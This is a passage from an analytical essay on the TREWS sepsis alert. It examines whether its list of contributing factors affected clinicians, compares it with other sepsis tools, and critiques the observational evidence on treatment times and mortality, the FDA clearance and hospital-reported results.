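Every TREWS user had the list, so there was no comparison group. Some hospitals got TREWS months before others, but comparing them can't isolate the list's effect, because at each hospital it arrived together with the alert, a new model, a silent icon and training sessions. At the interview hospital, the developers also delayed the alerts. Any of these changes could have made providers more willing to respond.

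Outside researchers have suggested an explanation for the system's success that doesn't mention the list. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why clinicians may have accepted TREWS and Sepsis Watch, a similar tool at Duke University Hospital. Developers could check the alerts against known diagnoses, the tools helped staff coordinate care, and clinicians who didn't trust them could easily ignore them. This explanation is also a guess, but it fits the known facts about TREWS about as well as the black-box explanation.

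Even a record of who had looked at the factors wouldn't have shown whether reading them changed decisions. Providers might confirm obvious cases of sepsis at once and read the factors only when a patient puzzles them. Alerts whose factors they read would then be confirmed less often, even if reading them had no influence on the decision.

### A trial that would isolate the list

A hospital could test whether showing the factors changes decisions by randomly assigning providers to see the alert page with or without them. Everything else would have to stay the same, including the model, the threshold, the icon, the training and the form for dismissing an alert. A third group could see the measurements without the stars, to show whether the ranking adds anything to a plain list of values.

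Randomizing providers would be better than randomizing individual alerts, because a provider who saw a starred lactate on Monday might look for the lactate on Tuesday, even if Tuesday's page didn't list it. Colleagues also talk about shared patients, so some of the effect could still spread between groups. Assigning whole units would reduce this problem, but the trial would then need more alerts, because providers in the same unit tend to behave alike.

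The trial should count confirmations separately for patients with and without sepsis. Physicians who didn't know the provider's answer would need to judge which patients had sepsis, since the retrospective sepsis label depends partly on what the provider ordered.

TREWS produced enough alerts for a trial comparing two versions of the page. If the 31,591 alerts in the preprint had been split evenly between the versions, the trial could probably have detected a change of about one percentage point in the response rate. Effects on missed sepsis are harder to measure. In the stricter group of 2,463 patients with a long course of antibiotics, providers dismissed 29% of the alerts. A trial of that size would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 24%, but could easily have missed a smaller one. These rough calculations treat every alert as independent. Many alerts went to the same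 providers, so a real trial would need to be larger.

### Sepsis Watch, a tool without explanations

The team behind Sepsis Watch chose not to have the tool explain its risk scores. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, who helped build it, give several reasons in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019). Experts often disagree about who has sepsis, and regulations promote the same treatment whatever the cause. The team also doubted that users could reliably understand how a deep learning model connects its inputs to its output. Clinicians instead received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based on a drug label, with a warning that the tool provided no rationale for a high score.

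Sepsis Watch scored emergency department patients every hour, estimating whether each would meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitored the scores on an iPad. If a patient's score was above 60%, or the patient already met the criteria, the nurse phoned the emergency physician, who decided whether to treat for sepsis. About 20% of patients above the threshold went on to meet the criteria, a precision not far below TREWS's.

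The team tried to earn trust in other ways. They tested the model on the hospital's own records, presented its successes and failures at staff meetings, and had clinicians review cases to help set the threshold. They also registered a clinical trial in advance, with an outside board to monitor safety. An anthropologist with separate funding studied the result through 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinicians may have believed the model too readily at first but adjusted with experience. If so, they learned when to doubt it without a list of factors.

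Clinicians still needed reasons. Nurses at Duke made a habit of reading the patient's chart before phoning a physician so that they could answer questions, although nobody on the design team had told them to. Sendak and colleagues argue that a clinical decision has to be explainable even though a model's output doesn't have to be, and that connecting the two takes considerable work. The Duke nurses did some of this work themselves. The TREWS list may have saved providers part of the same effort, which would be a benefit even if the list never changed a diagnosis.

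Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, beginning four months after the launch. The nurses trusted the tool more than the physicians did, and their trust grew as they saw it identify patients correctly. Physicians sometimes asked the nurses why a patient was at high risk, and they couldn't say. Some physicians said they needed to know how and why the model had made its prediction.

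One physician concluded that the model gave blood cultures a lot of weight, because every order for them seemed to bring a call about an hour later. A list of factors could have confirmed or corrected this. It might also have lowered the physician's opinion of the tool by showing that some alerts repeated a suspicion the physician already had.

Physicians who distrusted a particular warning reported that they sometimes still watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. Asking clinicians only whether they believed an alert would therefore be a poor way to measure its influence on their decisions.

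Sepsis Watch shows that a hospital can put an unexplained sepsis model into routine use. It doesn't show that TREWS would have done as well without its list of factors, because the two systems differed in too many other ways. With Sepsis Watch, a nurse phoned about the alert, which is much harder to ignore than the silent icon TREWS used. Duke used Sepsis Watch only in the emergency department of a large academic hospital, and its model was designed to predict sepsis before it developed, while TREWS at the interview hospital alerted only after organ dysfunction. Four of Sandhu's 15 interviewees had helped to develop Sepsis Watch.

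Sepsis Watch did give nurses some context. Their screen showed signs such as lactate and white blood cell count, but not which of them had raised the score. The physicians didn't see the screen, which may be one reason they trusted the tool less.

### The alert that clinicians disliked in Pennsylvania

Clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania responded much less favorably to a machine-learning sepsis alert. In *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, Ginestra, Giannini and Schweickert (2019) surveyed the nurses and providers caring for patients after an alert. Nine percent of providers and 30% of nurses said the alert had changed how they managed the patient. Within six hours of the alert, 16% of providers and 42% of nurses had found it helpful.

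These surveys asked clinicians how each alert affected care, which the TREWS logs don't measure. The surveys still relied on clinicians' own judgment of what had influenced them, but people probably remember a decision better a few hours later than in an interview about months of use.

*Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, a conference abstract based on 247 of the Pennsylvania alerts, gives some reasons for the poor reviews. Only 10% of the providers who responded identified a new clinical finding after the alert. Clinicians who found the alert unhelpful complained that irrelevant findings or abnormalities they already knew about had set it off.

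A better explanation wouldn't necessarily have solved this problem. If a doctor has been treating a patient's low blood pressure all morning, a star beside the blood pressure only makes it clearer that the alert contains nothing new. The abstract of the Pennsylvania study doesn't describe how the alert presented its reasons, so the study's results can't be used to estimate how TREWS would have worked without its list of factors.

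The models also differed in how many cases they caught. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, reports that the Pennsylvania model flagged 26% of patients with the condition and 2% of those without it. TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases, so its users had far more chances to see it succeed.

An individual flag, however, was almost as informative in Pennsylvania as at Johns Hopkins. In Pennsylvania, a patient with severe sepsis or septic shock was about 13 times as likely to be flagged as a patient without it. The equivalent figure for TREWS, calculated from the published totals, is about 16. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently, but it makes it less likely that unreliable flags alone explain the poor reviews.

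The results may also look more different than they were because the researchers measured different things. A TREWS provider who dismissed an alert in ten seconds as something they already knew counted toward the 89% adoption rate, while a provider in Pennsylvania who reacted the same way would presumably have said in the survey that the alert was unhelpful.

### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

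Clinicians often say they want to know why a model made a prediction. In interviews for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, conducted before an academic health system introduced a sepsis alert, participants wanted to know which factors went into its predictions. A hospital could show clinicians these factors and still see no change in care. An explanation can affect whether clinicians trust a tool, how often they agree with it and how often they are right, but a change in one doesn't necessarily bring a change in the others.

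An invented example uses 400 alerts, 100 of them for patients with sepsis. Its starting confirmation rates come from the TREWS logs, 71% for patients with the sepsis label and 25% for the others. In one version, a list of factors makes every alert more convincing and raises both rates by 10 percentage points. In the other, the list helps providers tell correct alerts from false ones, so the rate rises by 10 points for patients with sepsis and falls by 10 for the others.

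| | No list | List that persuades | List that informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed, with sepsis (of 100) | 71 | 81 | 81 |
| Confirmed, without sepsis (of 300) | 75 | 105 | 45 |
| Answers that agree with the alert | 146 | 186 | 126 |
| Correct answers | 296 | 276 | 336 |

The persuasive list produces the most agreement and the fewest correct answers. A hospital might still want it, because missing a case of sepsis is usually worse than a false alarm, but the 10 additional cases detected would come with 30 more false confirmations. Providers agree with the alert less often with the informative list than with no list, so researchers who treated agreement as success would choose the wrong page.

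The 2023 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues measured trust and agreement separately. For each of four real sepsis patients from a database, 24 intensive care clinicians decided whether to start, increase, reduce or stop intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They had no AI advice for the first patient and a written recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five measurements that most influenced how the model classified the patient. For the fourth, the chart compared alternative treatments instead.

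The chart of measurements is the most similar of these to the TREWS stars, although it also showed how far each value was from the average. Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they had this chart than when they had only the text. The advice also increased their confidence by 1.08 points more. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whichever form the advice took. Clinicians who hadn't seen the recommendation chose the same treatment 33% of the time.

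The result for agreement is uncertain because there were only 24 decisions for each kind of display. The true rate for any one display could plausibly have been anywhere from about 25% to 61%. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so participants may have rated the chart higher partly because they had already used the system once.

The clinicians' comments while deciding help explain why the chart had so little effect on their choices. Seven never let the advice influence a decision. Twelve accepted parts of it, for example following the recommendation on fluids but not on the drug.

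Some explanations raised new doubts. One clinician had assumed that the advice depended on the pressure in a large vein, but the chart showed a change in blood urea instead, so the clinician spent extra effort guessing at the model's reasoning. Another couldn't see why low urea would favor fluids and went against the recommendation. A starred factor could raise similar doubts for a provider using TREWS who didn't expect it.

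Sivaraman and colleagues couldn't determine whether the explanations improved decisions, because nobody knows which treatment would have been best for these patients. They had also deliberately picked cases in which the model disagreed with common practice. A sepsis alert is easier to check, since later evidence usually shows whether the patient had sepsis, even if experts disagree about some cases.

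A larger experiment, whose cases did have correct answers, tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a biased model (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*). According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to AI predictions with explanations and 231 to predictions without. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The explanations highlighted the parts of a medical image that had influenced the model.

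Jabbour and colleagues report that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. This gain can't be credited to the explanations alone because it includes the effect of the predictions. When the model was systematically biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't reverse the drop.

The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians could have seen that the model was relying on the wrong features, but their accuracy still didn't recover.

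This suggests that a list of factors may not expose bad alerts. A star beside an old diagnosis that has nothing to do with infection should make a provider more skeptical, but a busy provider may not think about it. Still, the TREWS list may have been easier to question than a highlighted image because it named each measurement and gave its value. Providers could also examine the patient, which the participants in the experiment could not.

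More recent work hasn't overturned these results. Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025), in *Who moved my scan?*, cite research in which AI with an explanation influenced doctors' decisions no more than AI without one. They suspect that doctors now care more about accuracy than about explanations, but that this could change if courts begin to hold doctors responsible for a model's mistakes. An explanation would then help document why a doctor followed or rejected the advice. The TREWS list could have served that purpose too, even if it didn't change decisions.

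Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, describe earlier findings on the effects of explanations as mixed or null, and argue that researchers have focused too much on whether users accept a model's advice. They observed six intensive care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating complex sepsis cases with eight kinds of AI-derived information, including unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done. Some of this information helped physicians resolve a contradiction or consider an alternative, without simply pushing them to accept a recommendation. Its value depended partly on whether it added to what the physician already knew.

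The study was about treatment rather than alerts, but the same thing could happen on the TREWS page. In the earlier example of the patient with a seizure, seeing the starred lactate could lead the provider to correctly dismiss the alert. The list would have improved the decision, but the log would show only a dismissal.

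## Treatment times, deaths and what they can be credited to

Patients with sepsis got antibiotics sooner, and fewer of them died, when a provider confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours. The developers reported both results as associations, but news coverage has tended to present them as effects of the software. It is hard to know how much of either difference TREWS caused. It is even harder to attribute any of it to the list of contributing factors, because every alert led to the same kind of page, whatever the provider then decided.

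### Antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner

Henry and colleagues compared the time from the alert to the first antibiotic order among the 3,775 patients whose treatment the alert could still have affected. They used quantile regression to estimate the median time, so a few very long waits could not distort the result. The adjusted median was 1.85 hours shorter with a timely confirmation than without one (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00). It was 1.12 hours shorter with a timely evaluation of either kind (0.87 to 1.30).

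The larger figure, which people usually quote, has the weaker comparison group. That group includes patients whose provider had just dismissed the alert, and a doctor who has recorded that a patient doesn't have sepsis is unlikely to order antibiotics for it in the next few minutes. A doctor who confirms the alert and orders antibiotics may be acting on a judgment made without help from TREWS.

Suppose an alert appears for ten patients with sepsis and influences no one. Doctors recognize the infection in five of them at the bedside and order antibiotics an hour after the alert. The other five cases are puzzling, and those patients get antibiotics three hours after the alert. If the doctors record their judgments on the alert page, they will confirm the first five alerts and dismiss the rest. The median time to antibiotics will be two hours shorter for the confirmed alerts, even though the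 alerts did not affect treatment.

The 1.12-hour result partly avoids this problem because dismissals count as answers. But a provider who answers an alert promptly is probably at a computer and thinking about that patient, which also makes a prompt order more likely.

Adjustment changed the confirmation result only slightly, from 1.90 hours to 1.85. But nobody had recorded how strongly the provider already suspected sepsis, which was the most important difference between the patients. The adjustment couldn't account for it, so the small change is not reassuring.

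A randomized trial can deal with this, and one has tested another machine-learning sepsis alert, in Thailand. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care. By three hours the difference was about 5.5 percentage points. So an alert of this kind can speed up treatment, and it would be surprising if TREWS never did. But the trial can't show how much of the 1.85 hours is a real effect, because it tested a different system at a single hospital and measured time from arrival.

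### Fewer deaths after prompt confirmation

The developers' mortality study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they started antibiotics. Providers confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them, and 14.6% of these patients died in hospital, compared with 19.2% of the other 2,657. After adjustment, the difference fell from 4.6 percentage points to 3.3 (1.7 to 5.1).

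This group is nearly twice the size of the one in the antibiotic analysis, although both came from the same five hospitals. The mortality study covered more visits, about 764,000 according to CIDRAP, and may also have had a looser rule for including patients. The preprint excluded anyone with an antibiotic *order* before the alert, while patients in the mortality study are described as flagged before antibiotic therapy began. If that means before the first dose, some of them may already have had an order when the alert appeared.

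Patients with a prompt confirmation also had less organ failure and shorter stays. Among patients whom the system had additionally flagged as high risk, the adjusted difference in mortality was 4.5 points (0.8 to 8.3). The developers took this as a sign that hospitals could pick out the patients who would benefit most from early treatment. I think the evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The interval contains the entire interval for the full group, and sicker patients would be expected to show a larger absolute difference even if the relative benefit were the same for everyone. For example, if prompt confirmation cut every patient's risk of death by 18% in relative terms, the difference would be 4.5 points in a group with a 25% risk.

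Sources also differ slightly on the relative reduction in mortality. The study's abstract gives 18.7%, while the developers' announcement, as reported in MLO's *Bayesian Health and Johns Hopkins University announce results that associate lives saved*, gives 18.2%. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, uses the abstract's figure. Half a percentage point hardly matters when the interval runs from about 9% to 27%, and it matters much less than how people interpret the number.

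CIDRAP reports that patients were 18% less likely to die "when clinicians acted on the tools alerts". The study measured whether a provider confirmed the alert on the alert page, so a provider who started antibiotics at once but never opened the page would have counted as not confirming it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* goes further and calls the study a "trial" that showed reduced mortality, although the study did not assign patients or hospitals to groups. The 2026 review is more careful and notes that confounding could remain because clinicians' responses were not randomized.

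### Who was in the comparison group

The 2,657 patients without a prompt confirmation were a mixed group. Providers dismissed or never answered the alert for 1,840 of them, and confirmed it after the three-hour window for the other 817.

These patients could have done worse for different reasons. Some dismissals were presumably mistakes that delayed treatment, and in those cases a better response to TREWS might have saved the patient. Other patients may have had a heart attack as well as an infection, which would have made the sepsis harder to recognize and harder to survive. Patients whose alerts were confirmed late may have looked fairly well at first and then deteriorated. Some alerts may have gone unanswered because the ward was short of staff, which would be bad for patients with or without TREWS. Because all these patients are in one group, we can't tell which of these problems the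 3.3-point difference reflects.

The developers adjusted for demographics, existing illnesses, severity, vital signs and laboratory results, including abnormal lactate. This was necessary because 75% of patients with a prompt confirmation had a lactate above 2, compared with 61% of the rest. More of the promptly confirmed patients survived, even though a high lactate is a bad sign. However, a high lactate also makes sepsis easier to recognize, and it appears in the record only if someone ordered the test.

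The mortality analysis did not adjust for provider characteristics, although these were among the strongest predictors of a prompt answer in the preprint. A conscientious doctor may answer alerts quickly, re-examine patients after an hour and notice when a drip has stopped running. That doctor's patients would do better, and in the analysis the improvement would look like an effect of the confirmation.

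The study excluded patients without sepsis, so it could not count harm from unnecessary antibiotics. In the preprint, providers confirmed more than 5,000 alerts on patients without the retrospective sepsis label. If many of those patients got antibiotics they didn't need, some will have had side effects, and a full assessment of TREWS would have to weigh those against any benefit.

### An alert made of coin flips

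A month after the mortality study appeared, Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls* that its results were "likely to be severely biased". Their main concern was that sepsis care might already be under way before the alert. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a lactate test and cultures, and the results help set off the alert. The doctor then confirms it and gives the antibiotics already planned. Nemati and colleagues thought this especially likely with TREWS because it waited for verifiable symptoms before alerting.

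To show how large the resulting bias could be, they simulated an alert that used no information about patients' conditions. They took the records of emergency patients with sepsis at two health systems, in San Diego and Atlanta, and flipped a simulated coin repeatedly from the moment of triage, counting the first head as the "alert". They then used a second, weighted coin to pick 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 for a "confirmed" group. Everyone else went into the comparison group, including all the patients with no lactate result.

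| | "Confirmed" | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego: patients | 658 | 2,745 |
| San Diego: median hours to antibiotics | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| San Diego: died in hospital | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| Atlanta: patients | 1,614 | 5,942 |
| Atlanta: median hours to antibiotics | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Atlanta: died in hospital | 3.6% | 5.1% |

No clinician saw this alert, so it can't have prevented any deaths. Yet in both places the "confirmed" patients got antibiotics sooner and died less often. The difference in deaths remained after adjustment for age, sex, chronic illness, severity and the lactate value. It disappeared only when Nemati and colleagues also adjusted for whether the patient had a lactate result at all.

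This shows convincingly that the method can produce an apparent survival benefit when there is none. It doesn't establish that this happened at Johns Hopkins, because the size of the bias depends on the 60% rule, which the critics invented. Every patient in their "confirmed" group had a lactate result, but real providers might be much less influenced by whether someone had ordered the test.

Three of the mortality study's authors made this objection in a reply, and they had the data to back it up. Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*, counted what clinicians had ordered in the 24 hours before each alert:

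| Ordered before the alert | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| Blood cultures | 70.1% | 51.4% |
| Fluids | 55.6% | 47.7% |

Nemati and colleagues were therefore right about the direction of the difference, but it was much smaller than in their simulation. Adams and colleagues then repeated the mortality analysis, also adjusting for these orders, their timing, the time of day and how busy the unit was. The adjusted difference fell from 3.3 percentage points to 2.73 (1.06 to 4.52), a 15.2% relative reduction in mortality. In patients with a prompt confirmation, organ failure scores still worsened slightly less by 72 hours, and survivors' median stay was about nine hours shorter.

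Adams and colleagues conclude that the extra adjustment makes no substantive difference. I mostly agree as far as the critics' strongest claim goes. If the whole result were an artifact of earlier lactate tests, it should have vanished, as it did in the simulation. But the difference in deaths has shrunk by about 40%, from 4.6 points to 3.3 to 2.7, as the analysis accounted for more. They acknowledge that nobody can directly measure how strongly a provider suspected sepsis at the time of the alert. An order for blood cultures is a crude substitute, since one doctor may order them as a routine precaution and another because the patient looks terrible. I'd guess that a perfect measure would shrink the gap further, but I don't know whether it would close it.

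I think the most informative figure in the reply is that for 70.1% of patients with a prompt confirmation (2,958 of 4,220), someone had ordered blood cultures before the TREWS alert, on average a little over an hour earlier. People order blood cultures because they are considering an infection, so in most of the cases that look like successes for the alert, it probably wasn't what first made anyone think of one. The alert could still have helped by raising the patient's priority or reminding a busy team to give the antibiotics.

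The remaining 1,262 patients with a prompt confirmation had no such order, and neither did 1,291 of the patients in the comparison group. Comparing deaths between these two sets of patients would be a better test of whether TREWS alerted doctors to sepsis they hadn't considered. Adams and colleagues don't report that comparison. Other kinds of confounding could still have affected it, but the simplest version of the critics' explanation could not.

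Both sides have commercial interests. Saria and Henry stand to earn money from TREWS, and Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded Healcisio, a startup from the University of California San Diego. The critics' paper used other hospitals' records, so it is not an independent evaluation of TREWS. Nobody outside the development team seems to have published a study measuring TREWS's effect on patients.

Because the hospitals got TREWS at different times, researchers could instead have compared deaths among *all* sepsis patients at each hospital before and after its launch. The result would not have depended on sorting patients by how their provider answered. In the coin-flip exercise, for example, overall mortality did not change, so a before-and-after comparison would have correctly found no benefit. Other changes at the hospitals could still have skewed the comparison. The researchers who ran the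 mortality study called for large randomized trials to confirm their findings.

### From a confirmation to the list of factors

Even if the remaining 2.7 points are entirely real and confirming an alert promptly does save lives, this would not be an effect of showing the contributing factors. The study compares different responses to the same page, and providers who dismissed an alert had access to the same list of factors as those who confirmed it.

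Several other parts of TREWS could account for a benefit. Nemati and colleagues suggest that the developers must have in mind earlier recognition of sepsis, an interface that guides staff through the steps of treatment, or both. A provider could benefit from either without reading any of the starred factors.

The list could have contributed by persuading some providers to confirm an alert they would otherwise have dismissed or put off. A rough calculation shows how small its contribution might be. If the list led to prompt confirmation for 5 more patients in every 100 with sepsis, and each of those patients gained the full 2.7-point reduction in risk, it would prevent about 14 deaths per 10,000 patients with sepsis, or nine among the 6,877 in the study. That benefit would justify showing the list, but a trial would need more than a million patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80%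 chance of detecting it. Researchers who want to know whether the factors help will have to measure something the page affects more directly, such as the accuracy of providers' answers.

The list could also have done harm in some cases, for example by making a false alarm more convincing. The mortality study would not have detected harm from false alarms, because it included only patients with sepsis.

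### What the FDA cleared in 2026

The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis device on April 30, 2026, after a validation study of 7,732 visits by 7,298 patients at four hospitals. This study had a better reference standard than the TREWS papers. A computer first set aside visits with no sign of infection and related organ damage, and physicians then reviewed all the others without knowing the computer's results. They also checked a sample of the visits set aside.

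The physicians found sepsis in 233 visits. The device had flagged 185 of these within 24 hours of onset, or 79.4% (74.2 to 84.6). It correctly left 6,715 of the other 7,499 visits unflagged, or 89.5% (88.8 to 90.2).

The company's target, set in advance, was for the *lower* end of each confidence interval to be above 80%. The result for visits without sepsis met the target easily, but the result for visits with sepsis, 79.4%, did not. The device caught 185 of the 233 sepsis cases and would have needed to catch roughly 198 to meet the target. The FDA cleared it anyway on the "totality" of its performance. One consideration was that the Bayesian Health device has a harder task than the product it was compared with, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. The Bayesian Health device monitors every adult patient, while ImmunoScore is only for patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis.

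A 510(k) clearance means that the FDA considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, as CIDRAP explains. It doesn't require evidence that patients live longer, and the public file has no results on treatment times or deaths. The file also doesn't support every claim in the publicity. CIDRAP describes a system that flags sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it, but in the validation study a flag counted as correct if it came up to 24 hours before or after onset, so some of the 185 successes may have come after the sepsis had begun.

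The study's weakest result is that only 11.7% of flags were correct. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 38% of answered alerts that providers confirmed in the TREWS logs. The 38% is based on providers' opinions, with at most one counted per visit, while the 11.7% is based on checking every flag, including repeats, against the physicians' later review.

A patient without sepsis might be flagged three times in two days. If the provider confirms the alert by mistake, the confirmation rate in the TREWS logs goes up. In the FDA study, the same patient adds three wrong flags, which lowers the precision.

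Repeat flags explain much of the low figure. The device produced 1,895 flags, of which 221 were correct, or about 1.2 for each of the 185 sepsis visits it caught. The 1,674 incorrect flags came mostly from the 784 visits without sepsis that it flagged, at around two per visit. If each visit is counted once, about 19% of the flagged visits had sepsis, which is closer to the 25% for TREWS. The TREWS figure was measured against the retrospective sepsis label.

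The device still seems to have flagged more patients unnecessarily than TREWS did. It flagged 10.5% of visits without sepsis, about twice the rate in the earlier data. Part of the gap may come from the different hospitals and definitions of sepsis, and the model has also changed. About seven of every eight flags are wrong or badly timed. The explanation behind each flag matters more because clinicians have more false alarms to rule out. The company's plan for monitoring the device after its release covers the accuracy of the flags but doesn't mention how clinicians use the summary of factors.

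### Results from Cleveland Clinic

Bayesian Health's tool has spread beyond Johns Hopkins to other health systems, including Cleveland Clinic, University of Rochester Medicine and MemorialCare (MedCity News, 2026). In September 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved the tool for a New Technology Add-on Payment, which gives hospitals extra money for using certain new products.

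The most detailed results from a later user come from Cleveland Clinic, which piloted the software at two of its hospitals and reported that it identified more cases of sepsis with fewer false alerts (Cleveland Clinic, 2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic to expand AI sepsis detection* (2025) gives figures for Fairview Hospital, where the pilot included more than 3,330 patients in 2024 and early 2025. Compared with the hospital's older tools, false alerts fell tenfold, identified cases rose by 46%, and seven times as many cases had an alert before the patient received antibiotics.

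The last of these is the most interesting, because an alert that comes after the antibiotics can't speed them up. But it is hard to interpret without the starting figure, since a sevenfold rise could take a hospital from 2% of its cases to 14%, or from 10% to 70%. The tenfold drop in false alerts also depends on how bad the old tools were, and the pop-up that TREWS replaced in Maryland suggests they can be very bad.

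These are a hospital's own figures from a press release, and they describe how the alert performed. The published summary gives no death rates and no information on whether doctors at Fairview looked at the factors behind a flag.
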